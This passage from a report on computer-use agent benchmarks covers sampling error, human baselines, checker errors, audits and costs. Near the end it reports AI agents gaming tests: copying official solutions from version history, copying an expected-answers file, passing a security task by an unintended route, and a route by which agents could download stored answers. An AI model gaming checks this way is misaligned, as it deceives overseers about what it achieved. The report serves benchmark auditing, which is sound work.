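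They should also say how they handle crashes. Aggarwal and colleagues repeat an episode if the infrastructure failed, but score it as it stands if the agent failed. Scoring every crash as zero would make the agent's result depend partly on how reliable the machines were.

Excluding tasks changes the denominator and often the score. Suppose an agent passes 307 of the 361 OSWorld tasks that don't require Google Drive, a success rate of 85.0%. If the researchers had kept the eight Google Drive tasks and the login had failed on all of them, the same agent would have scored 83.2%. Small exclusions can be hard to spot. The 20.6% completion rate for Claude Opus 4.8 matches 22 tasks out of 107 but no whole number of tasks out of 108, which suggests that one task had no score.

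Excluding more tasks can make two results impossible to compare. Aggarwal and colleagues start with 295 OSWorld tasks and select 50 on which agents show a similar pattern of scores as on all 295. This cuts evaluation time by 84.9% and nearly preserves the agents' ranking. They select 52 tasks from the successor benchmark in the same way, and GPT-6 Astra's average partial score on those tasks is 76.9%. The 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 is a binary completion rate on roughly twice as many tasks, so comparing the two figures directly would greatly exaggerate the difference between the models.

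The tasks may also change. Each numbered release of *OSWORLD 2.0* locks the versions of the tasks, websites, code and machine images. The maintainers publish corrections as a new release and warn against comparing scores across releases.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only a small number of the tasks people might give an agent, and a different set of similar tasks would produce a somewhat different score. For an agent with a success rate p on n tasks, the usual estimate of the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval. If researchers drew many random sets of tasks and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate.

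For a score of 85% on 361 tasks, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 361) = 0.0188, or 1.9 points, and the margin is 3.7 points. The table also includes the best completion rate in *OSWORLD 2.0* and an agent that passes half of Windows Agent Arena.

| Success rate | Tasks | Margin at 95% confidence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 361 | ±3.7 points | 81.3% to 88.7% |
| 50% | 154 | ±7.9 points | 42.1% to 57.9% |
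| 20.6% | 108 | ±7.6 points | 13.0% to 28.2% |

The formula assumes that each score is 0 or 1. When some scores fall between 0 and 1, the scores vary less around the same average, so the formula's margin is too wide.

Repeating a run narrows the margin of error much less than adding new tasks would. For GPT-6 Astra's 90.8% on 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with a spread of 1.8 points between runs. Scores vary little between runs because the tasks are the same, and the agent passes most of the easy ones and fails most of the hard ones every time. If the 50 tasks were a random sample, averaging five runs would reduce the margin only from about 8.0 to 7.4 points.

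Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Suppose that, of 361 tasks, one agent passes 15 that the other fails and fails 5 that the other passes. It leads by 10 tasks, or 2.8 points. If the agents had scored around 85% on separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.2 points, and the lead could easily be luck. On shared tasks, only the 20 on which they disagree matter, and the margin falls to 2.4 points. Researchers need each agent's result on every task to do this calculation, which is a good reason to publish those results.

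These intervals leave out several other sources of error. They depend on the tasks being a random sample, but Xie and colleagues chose tasks from forums, tutorials and similar sources for popularity, helpfulness and diversity, and invented many of the tasks that involve several applications. An interval around an OSWorld score is therefore a poor guide to how often the agent would succeed in a particular office.

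The formula also treats the tasks as independent. At least ten tasks in Windows Agent Arena have both a Chrome and an Edge version, with nearly the same wording. An agent that can enlarge the default font in one browser can probably do so in the other. The benchmark therefore provides less information than 154 unrelated tasks would, and the true margin is wider than the formula gives. A proxy that fails halfway through a run has a similar effect, because it can cause many failures at once.

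The intervals also don't account for errors in the checkers, which adding more tasks would not remove, or for how researchers choose which result to highlight. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model and settings on their 50 OSWorld tasks. With so many combinations and so few tasks, the highest score is probably partly due to luck, and testing on a new set of tasks would be the fairest way to find out how much.

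## What a benchmark score says about an agent's ability

Agents now score well above people on OSWorld, but this achievement is narrower than it sounds. The human scores came from college students doing short tasks, and agents can do many of those tasks by writing code instead of using the screen. On tasks that take a person an hour or more, the same agents usually leave something unfinished.

### The human baselines

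In April 2024, Xie and colleagues' best model scored 12.24% on OSWorld, while their human testers scored 72.36%. That September, Bonatti and colleagues' agent scored 19.5% on Windows Agent Arena, compared with 74.5% for a person.

OSWorld's human testers were college students, according to Epoch AI, a research group that has reviewed the benchmark. They took a median of two minutes per task, but a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes. Epoch AI suspects that the students spent much of the extra time learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. Windows Agent Arena's human baseline comes from one person, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between people. Neither baseline measures what an experienced user of the software could do.

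An agent could score higher than the students who set the human score. Epoch AI assumes the students failed for several reasons, including unclear instructions, lack of motivation and broken tasks.

*AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that Simular's Agent S became the first agent to beat the students in December 2025, with 72.6%. Its lead was less than one task out of 361, and it made ten attempts at each task and kept one. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the results that the OSWorld team has verified, lists a closely related version that made one attempt per task and averaged 66.0%. Ten attempts are harmless on a virtual machine that resets, but a user can't let an agent send the same email ten times. The agent and the students also took different tests, because the OSWorld team had rewritten most of the instructions and checkers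 since the students' attempts.

### Current scores on OSWorld

Scores above the human baseline were common by September 2026. The table combines verified results from Yutori's copy with figures that R&D World (2026) took from the developers' system cards and launch materials.

| Agent | OSWorld-Verified score | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Verified, July 2026 |
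| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified, August 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 85.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | Verified, August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 80.7% | Verified, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | OpenAI |
| College students | 72.36% | Original paper, 2024 |

Each score has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the Claude models are too close to rank without their results on each task. Claude Fable 5 appears twice, with scores a point apart.

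Newer models have scored higher on part of the benchmark. On the 50 tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues selected, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both reached 91.6%. OpenAI has since advertised better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Anthropic promised output up to 30% faster in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Neither claim is an OSWorld score, so neither shows how much the new models' scores have changed on this benchmark.

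Progress on Windows Agent Arena is harder to track. The benchmark is missing from R&D World's comparison and from the computer-use results on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Its original scores are more than two years old, so they are a poor guide to how well current agents use Windows.

A score describes a model together with its settings and software, and the settings have changed since 2024 as well. The original OSWorld experiments stopped after 15 steps, while the verified results in the table allowed 100. In the results that Yutori reproduces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The software also affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a framework that can also act through code.

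Even so, better agents must account for most of the progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% in July 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026. Both were tested after the benchmark's major rewrite, with 100 steps and no special tool for running code.

### What OSWorld's tasks require

One of Epoch AI's two reviewers classified all 361 tasks that don't need Google Drive, judging whether an agent could finish each task in a terminal alone, whether code could replace much of the work on screen, and whether the task contained a serious error. The second reviewer checked a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed. These percentages are estimates, and other reviewers might classify some tasks differently.

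Most tasks are small parts of a larger job. Abhyankar and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, counted the fewest clicks, text entries and keyboard commands that each task needs. The median is six, which is enough to fill an image's background layer with green in GIMP. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, marking students' multiple-choice exams and entering the detailed scores in a spreadsheet, needs 104.

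About 15% of tasks can be done with only a terminal, the window where a user types commands. In some, the user asks for the command line, for example to force a frozen program to close. In others, such as installing a VS Code extension, a person might use the menus, but one command does the same job.

In a further 30% of tasks, code can replace much of the work on screen. In one task, the agent has to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. It must look at the screen to learn which file is open, but a short Python script can then make the changes.

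About 162 of the 361 tasks are in the two groups where an agent can do much or all of the task with code, and these could hide a weakness in using the screen. Suppose an agent passes 307 tasks, a score of 85%. If those include all 162, the agent passed only 145 of the other 199, or 73%.

The verified results record whether an agent had a tool for running code, but an agent without one can still run code by using the mouse and keyboard to open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, which had no such tool, install Python packages for handling spreadsheets. This doesn't matter to a user who just wants the spreadsheet filled in, but a company with an old accounts program that works only through its windows and menus would learn less from the score.

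Interpreting the instruction is sometimes the hardest part. In one task, the user wants the first text box aligned right on slide 3, centre on slide 4 and left on slide 5. This could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. On two of the slides, several text boxes also form a group, so "the first textbox" could be the group or only the top box. One reviewer considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other made a guess that matched the checker.

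Epoch AI reasons that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, since people passed 72%. The true share could be higher, because a person can guess correctly on an ambiguous task where an agent makes an equally reasonable guess and fails. The reviewers found fewer tasks ambiguous when they knew the conventions for that kind of document, so OSWorld partly measures familiarity with office conventions. Users would want an agent to know these conventions too, but that is a different skill from operating the software.

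About 10% of tasks contain serious errors, a rate that Epoch AI considers normal for AI benchmarks. Some have a wrong stored answer, such as 24.93 for a calculation where Epoch AI gets 25.27. Some checkers are too strict, like one for a task that asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month. It also requires both times to be noon, which the instruction never mentions. Other checkers are so lax that an agent asked to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet displayed at 260% can pass by shrinking it to an unreadable 10%. In a few tasks the user only asks a question, such as what to do about a website that keeps opening in Chrome, but the checker requires the agent to change something.

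Such errors can lower or raise a score. At high scores, they account for a large share of the remaining gap to 100%, so a difference between 86% and 90% may reflect the quirks of particular checkers more than skill.

The tasks also keep changing. Between the major update in July 2025 and the review, the OSWorld team changed about another 10% of the instructions. About 10% of tasks depend on live websites. One checker looks for elements at exact positions in the code of a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign would make the task impossible. The same agent therefore scores higher after tasks are repaired and lower after website changes break them.

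### Results on longer tasks

*OSWORLD 2.0* was a response to how short these tasks are. Its median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original's, and 69.6% of its 108 tasks take more than an hour. Before release, two people independently completed each task, and the researchers removed those that stayed infeasible or ambiguous. The new benchmark should therefore have fewer of the faults that Epoch AI found in the original.

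The best results from June 2026 were much lower than on OSWorld, especially for binary completion, which requires every checkpoint.

| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
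| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

The leading agents in this table score about 80% on the original OSWorld. Their scores here are lower partly because the standard is stricter, but that doesn't explain why they also missed about half of the partial credit.

Completion rates fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and all of them scored zero on tasks longer than that. Each of these groups contains only a fraction of the 108 tasks, so the overall decline is more reliable than any single figure.

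To find out why agents failed, the researchers tagged each task with the difficulties it contains and examined the trajectories of three models. For each difficulty, they recorded whether the agent overcame it, failed because of it, or never properly faced it. This avoids blaming a difficulty for a failure that happened earlier.

The agents were weakest at finding or keeping track of information that the instruction didn't supply, and had much less trouble with individual clicks and commands. In the expense-claim task, for example, the agent has to find the user's employee details in an earlier report. Agents also missed messages that arrived partway through a task, lost track of stated requirements, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check.

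The strongest models had different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 earned a partial score of 51.2% on tasks that demand visual precision, against 43.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. On tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user, Opus 4.7 scored higher, with 52.0% against 43.1%. The first comparison covers 45 tasks, but the second covers only six, so its nine-point gap equals the credit for about half of one task.

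The models also used different methods. GPT-5.5 used code, files and direct requests to applications for 78% of its activity, and did worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen. Opus 4.7 used code and the visible interface about equally. MiniMax M3 switched between the two more than the others did and scored zero on 45% of its runs. But it was also a weaker model, and each model tried each task only once, so this doesn't show that switching caused the failures.

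No model spent more than 7% of its activity on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore predicts large gains from agents that monitor and correct themselves, but this depends on why the share is so low. If agents fail to recognise their mistakes, giving them more time for repairs won't help much.

### Partial scores reported as success rates

By August 2026, companies were reporting partial scores of 62% to 73% on *OSWORLD 2.0*. The June leader's partial score was 54.8%. Comparing the August scores with the 20.6% success rate from June would wrongly suggest that agents had more than tripled their success rate in two months.

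Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists both measures where it can:

| Agent and tester | Partial score | Binary completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark's authors | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | 62.6% | not published | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% | |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release |
| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | |
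| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 72.6% | not published | August release, offline subset |
| Sai, Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, modified tasks and grading |

Excluding the modified version, the best completion rate rose substantially, from 20.6% to 32.0%, though some of the gain may come from changes between the two releases. The ranking also depends on the measure. Sai is six points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 on partial score but almost four points behind on completion. The completion gap is about four tasks and could easily be chance.

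Mistaking one measure for the other leads to bad decisions. Cross describes Sai's 73% as a success rate and concludes that the agent could handle roughly three quarters of tasks without human intervention. But Sai's completion rate is 28.3%, so people would have to finish or correct about 72% of tasks.

OpenAI labels its figure a partial score, and a footnote defines the offline subset as the tasks that work without internet access. In the same table, Claude Opus 5 scores 70.2% on that subset, in a run by the benchmark's team. That score is fairer to compare with GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% than most rows on Steel.dev's list, but the page's scores are the best at any level of reasoning effort, which tends to make a model look better.

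### Speed and cost

Two agents with the same score can differ greatly in how long they take and what they cost. *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, the project in which Aggarwal and colleagues selected their 50 OSWorld tasks, measures both separately. Timing starts when the agent receives the instruction and stops when it finishes or reaches its limit. It excludes preparing the machine and running the checker. Every agent uses the same kind of virtual machine, and the system records how much time the agent and the environment each took.

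On the OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6% at its highest reasoning setting, taking an average of 127 seconds and costing $0.71 per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash got the same score in almost the same time for $0.11 per task. At its lowest setting, GPT-6 Astra took 90 seconds and scored 90.8%, lower by less than one task out of 50. The open-weight model Kimi K3 matched the score of one of GPT-6 Astra's settings but took 4.4 times as long.

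Aggarwal and colleagues look for agents on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A buyer can ignore agents off the frontier and choose among the rest by budget. On the longer tasks from *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra at its high setting and Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium are both on the frontier for cost. GPT-6 Astra earned a partial score of 75.0% for $7.39 per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 59.9% for $2.91.

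An agent can finish tasks faster when it reasons more. On OSWorld, the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort and 268 at medium, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations. Gemini 3.8 Flash took about twice as long on OSWorld at medium effort as at low, and its score didn't improve. On the *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks, the same change raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%.

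An agent can also take longer on a faster machine, evidently because current models are adapted to slower ones. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to a few hundredths of a second or less, GPT-6 Astra's average time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, it received a screenshot taken before the window appeared and spent another 5.8 seconds getting a second one.

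Times from different laboratories are hard to compare. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on *OSWORLD 2.0*, based on simulated response times for the offline subset. Aggarwal and colleagues measured about 21 minutes per task at the model's highest setting, on their own selection of tasks.

Cost per attempt can also mislead when most attempts fail. Dividing the cost per task in *OSWORLD 2.0* by the completion rate gives about $350 for each task that Claude Opus 4.8 completed, $185 for Opus 4.7 and $52 for MiniMax M3. However, MiniMax M3 completed only about five tasks, and the $52 doesn't include what a user would have to pay someone to identify them.

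### New tasks as old ones become too easy

When most agents pass most tasks, a benchmark no longer separates them well. This is already happening to newer and longer tests. GPT-6 Astra earned more than 90% of the credit on MyPCBench and CUA-World, two 2026 benchmarks that Aggarwal and colleagues also ran. People can write harder tasks by hand, but each task and its checker take hours to build, and the next models may pass those tasks within months.

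Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) automate the process in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*. Their system, CUA-SEE, first runs several agents on OSWorld tasks. It discards runs where the setup or environment failed, then sorts the tasks by whether all, some or none of the agents can do them. AI agents write new versions that are harder or use more of the software's features. For each new version, one agent builds an example of a correct result and another writes checkers for each requirement. They review each other's work before the task enters the next round.

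More varied tasks are probably as useful as harder ones. According to Wang and colleagues, OSWorld's tasks use less than 20% of the features in its main applications, and the new tasks cover 3.65 times as many. The average score across five agents fell from 60.6% in the first round of new tasks to 47.5% in the fourth. Kimi K2.6 fully passed 89% of the starting tasks but only 19% of those in the fourth round.

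Lower scores leave room for improvement, but they don't necessarily separate agents better. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Seed 2.1 Pro and Qwen 3.7-Plus scored between 73% and 89% on CUA-SEE's starting tasks and between 44.6% and 53.6% in the fourth round, so their scores moved closer together. CUA-SEE has a second method, designed to find one agent's particular weaknesses, which may be more useful to a developer than another ranking.

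The new checkers agreed with human judgments 84.0% of the time, so some of the difficulty in later rounds may come from checkers rejecting good work. Scores from different rounds are also based on different tasks, the same problem Epoch AI found in OSWorld's updates. Wang and colleagues can still compare agents fairly by running them all on the same round, but measuring progress over a year would require keeping the old tasks and running the new agents on them too.

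## How often the checkers are wrong

Checkers can make an agent's score too low by rejecting correct work or too high by accepting incorrect work. Auditors who reviewed recorded OSWorld failures found that the agent had done the task correctly in about one in seven. Few people have checked for undeserved passes, so much less is known about how common they are.

### Four problems with a verdict

The line-spacing task from earlier sections shows how a checker can reject a correct result. An empty line separates the two paragraphs that the agent has to format. An agent that selects both paragraphs together also double-spaces the empty line, while an agent that formats them one at a time leaves it alone. Few users would care about the difference, but a checker that compares against a single correct copy rejects one of the two documents. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) lists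 this among OSWorld's false rejections. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another, in which the agent had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. The checker rejected the agent's filename, "Mount Huashan.jpg", but would have accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" or "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

A false acceptance occurs when the checker passes a wrong result. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the places along the way, it will also pass a driving route through the same places.

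Some tasks are unintentionally impossible. One OSWorld task concerns the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery data, so no agent could pass.

In other cases, the checker has too little evidence to decide. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave a model judge a financial memo they knew was correct, but their software had extracted only the text and tables, not the charts. The judge wrote that it could not verify the charts' data, then marked those items correct anyway. Recordings of computer use can have the same gap. A screenshot may show the right option selected in a settings window without showing whether the program saved it.

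### An audit of 150 recorded failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of these problems in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. In July 2026 they checked 150 public recordings that five benchmarks had scored as failures to see whether each agent had really failed. The benchmarks were OSWorld, WebArena, WorkArena, VisualWebArena (whose web tasks depend on images) and AssistantBench (whose questions the agent must answer from the open web).

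Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 recordings using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 recordings on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and a random sample of 30 on which they had agreed. Dong and colleagues used the human groups' label where the two groups agreed and a majority vote where they didn't. For the other 46 recordings, they kept the label that both models had given.

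| Benchmark | Failures audited | Genuine | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% | 9.8% to 29.4% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% | 9.7% to 41.9% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% | 4.5% to 32.1% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 13.8% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% | 9.7% to 41.9% |
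| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% | 10.4% to 22.0% |

Across all five benchmarks, false rejections made up 10.7% of the recorded failures (interval 6.7% to 16.6%), broken tasks 4.7% (2.3% to 9.3%) and unclear cases 3.3% (1.4% to 7.6%). Dong and colleagues give the interval for the total, and the other intervals use the same method, Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

The intervals for single benchmarks are too wide to rank them, but the causes of error differ. WebArena's string checks rejected acceptable answers, such as a correct list of five recommended books. On AssistantBench, the problem was the websites. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. WorkArena checks database records, so it is less likely to reject a correct answer because of its form, though a sample of 24 could easily miss an error rate of 5% or 10%.

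The estimate also depends on who judges the recordings. On the 104 recordings that everyone labelled, Claude Sonnet found wrong verdicts in 7.7%, GPT-5.5 and one human group each found them in 13.5%, and the other human group found them in 20.2%. That set deliberately includes every case on which the models disagreed, so it exaggerates how much judges differ in general. Still, a confidence interval based only on sample size understates the uncertainty.

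When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. GPT-5.5 detected 8 false rejections instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet detected 6 instead of 10. An audit based only on text logs would therefore make a checker look more accurate than it is.

For the 122 genuine failures, Dong and colleagues recorded the earliest mistake that made the attempt unsuccessful.

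| Where the attempt went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and checking: repeating an action that had no effect (36), stopping too soon (8), missing or botching a check (4) | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning: repeating a plan that didn't work (20), breaking the instruction (18), relying on a feature that doesn't exist (5) | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution: clicking the wrong thing (9), misusing a tool (6), losing earlier information (2) | 17 | 13.9% |
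| Other causes | 6 | 4.9% |
| Cause unclear | 8 | 6.6% |

One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". A developer who saw only the score of zero might have tried to improve how accurately the agent clicked, but grounding errors account for only 9 of the 122 failures. These diagnoses are less certain than the verdicts. Cohen's kappa between the two models, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.71 on verdicts and 0.41 on causes.

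The audit's main limit is that it included only recordings the checkers had scored as failures. Dong and colleagues can therefore estimate how often checkers rejected good work, but not how many of the recorded successes on the benchmarks were false.

### What false rejections do to a score

In the audit, OSWorld's checkers had rejected correct work in 8 of 57 failures (14%). If an agent scores 80% and the same share of its failures are correct work, its true success rate is 2.8 points higher (0.20 × 0.14 = 0.028), or 82.8%. The interval around 8 of 57 is 7.3% to 25.3%, so the correction could be from 1.5 to 5.1 points.

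The same 14% may not apply to a stronger agent. A checker can only wrongly reject correct work, and weak agents produce little of that. As an agent improves, it genuinely fails less often, but faulty checkers still reject some of its correct work. The share of false rejections among its recorded failures should therefore rise, even if the checkers don't get any worse.

Cui and colleagues' human review of OSWorld fits this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.9% on the 361 tasks, which leaves about 159 failures. One annotator found 37 false rejections among them and the other found 35. They agreed on 34, or 21% of the failures. Counting those 34 as passes would raise the score to about 65%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, scored 22.4%, which leaves about 280 failures. The review doesn't directly report how many of these were false rejections, but its accuracy figures imply about 20 to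 30, or 7% to 11%.

False rejections could make up an even larger share of failures for the highest-scoring agents. An agent that scores 90% on OSWorld fails only about 36 tasks. If it also had half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34 false rejections, they would account for nearly half of its failures. The share could also fall, because maintainers repair checkers and developers may train their agents to do things the way the checkers expect.

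### Wrong results that pass

A full correction has to count false acceptances as well. If s is the reported success rate, r the share of failures that were really correct, and a the share of passes that were really wrong, then:

true success rate = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)r

If an agent scores 80% and 14% of its recorded failures were really successes, the two kinds of error cancel when 3.5% of its recorded passes were really failures. Passes outnumber failures four to one at that score, so a low error rate among passes offsets a higher one among failures.

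The best direct evidence for OSWorld comes from Cui and colleagues, who reviewed every attempt that the checkers had passed and found no false acceptances. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was none in about 202 passes, which is consistent with a true false-acceptance rate of up to about 1.9%. However, they did this review to explain why their own model judge disagreed with the checkers, so an independent count would be useful. Epoch AI, which found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, also found checkers that accept plainly bad results. These findings can both be right, because a lax checker produces a false acceptance only when an agent makes the particular mistake it misses.

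The same benchmark can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that flaws in WebArena's string matching inflate agents' measured performance by 5.2%. In their audit, Dong and colleagues found that WebArena's answer checks also rejected correct answers.

An agent can benefit from a lax checker without trying to exploit it. Zhu and colleagues found that a program that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. That is more than an agent built on GPT-4o passes. The empty program scores this well because some of the requests are impossible to grant, and the checker counts an empty reply as a correct refusal.

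A separate problem is that models can exploit checkers deliberately, though the clearest evidence comes from outside desktop benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in late 2025 that GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a specific software flaw in one security task, but passed by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common.

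Newer models have cheated far more often on some tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,810 passes on five benchmarks, mostly of coding and tool use. It counts a pass as unearned if the agent didn't really solve the task, and as a violation only if the recording also shows that the agent knowingly exploited a weakness. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, violations rose from 24% of passed tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. Many of these agents had found the official solution in the project's version history. The rate then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions varied between models, so changes in the models' behaviour may not fully explain these differences, but the figures show that most passes on a benchmark can be unearned.

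OSWorld was not among the five, but it has a similar weakness. XLANG Lab stores the correct copies of files on Hugging Face, a public website for models and datasets, and OSWorld's agents have internet access, so an agent could in principle download the answer. Shi and colleagues found a similar case in one of their own office tasks, where an agent that was supposed to write two financial risk reports opened the file of expected answers and copied them word for word.

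### The repair of July 2025

XLANG Lab put more than 400 hours of work into four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld in April 2024. Users, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, still reported about 300 problems. A team of around ten people spent about two months on them and released the result as OSWorld-Verified.

Changes to websites had broken many tasks. Speedtest.net had removed the export button that one task needed, and the car rental company Budget had started blocking automated visitors. The team replaced some heavily protected sites with similar ones, widened booking periods from four months to eight or more, and rewrote checks that relied on a page's exact structure so that they used its URL instead.

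Other problems came from the benchmark's own design. OSWorld had marked changing the VS Code background as infeasible, until agents did it with an extension. The team added limits such as "using only built-in features" to some instructions, and accepted several correct answers for other tasks that had allowed only one. It also changed spreadsheet checks to ignore harmless differences such as a dollar sign, and colour checks to accept a range of shades.

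Some tasks had failed before the agent started. One preparation script moves the cursor to the ninth line of a document by pressing the down arrow eight times. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place. The script that opens files now waits for the program to finish loading.

The team preferred changing checkers to changing instructions, to keep new scores reasonably close to old ones. But it replaced the old tasks in place and asked users to compare new results only with other new results. A rise from a 2024 score to a 2026 score therefore reflects both agents' progress and the repairs. XLANG Lab mixed the two versions when it described the leading agent's 60.76% as 84.4% of human ability. The team could have separated the two effects by running the old and new checkers on the same final machine states, but the announcement reports only new runs.

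The repair probably made comparisons between laboratories fairer. Before it, some laboratories had fixed faulty tasks privately, and some had altered tasks to get higher scores. XLANG Lab now offers to run agents itself under the same conditions.

The repair left many faults in place. The OSWorld recordings audited by Dong and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues all came from the repaired version.

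### How to audit a benchmark

Someone who relies on a benchmark can check its scoring in six steps. Xie and colleagues have published the recordings behind their verified OSWorld results, so an auditor can practise on those before running an agent.

1. Fix the versions and save the evidence. Record which tasks, checkers and machine image the test uses. Keep every screenshot and action, along with a copy of each file or setting that the checker reads, because the next reset will erase them.

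2. Test the checkers before testing an agent. Give each one a correct result, an untouched starting state, a corrupted file and a correct result reached in an unusual way. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of 240 office tasks, gave full marks to all its reference solutions, but 22 of its checkers also gave some credit for an empty folder. Then change one important number in an otherwise correct result. When Shi and colleagues did this to 38 documents, none of their automatically generated checkers failed the document. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 took off at most 10.7%.

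3. Sample passes as well as failures. An agent that scores 85% on 361 tasks has about 54 failures, few enough to review them all, and 307 passes. A random sample of 100 passes is a reasonable start. If none of them is false, the true rate of false acceptances is probably below 4%.

4. Have two people label each attempt independently, without seeing the checker's verdict. Besides success and failure, they need labels for a broken task and for insufficient evidence. They should look through the actions as well as the result, since a perfect report may have come from an answer file. A third person can settle disagreements.

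5. Calculate the corrected score with the formula above, leaving out the broken tasks, and publish it beside the original score with intervals for both error rates. The corrected score applies only to the agent in the audit, so a fair comparison with another agent needs a second audit.

6. Repair the faults, then run the agent again. Rescoring the saved results is enough when the only fault was a strict checker. A loophole needs fresh attempts, because Luo and colleagues found that a patch could block the trick an agent had used and still leave the same answer within reach by another route. The repaired benchmark should get a new version number, and every agent on the leaderboard needs a new score.

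## Why a single reward at the end makes training slow and costly

Reinforcement learning with a checker's score as the reward improves agents, but slowly, because each episode provides only one score for all the actions in it.

### The same weight for every action

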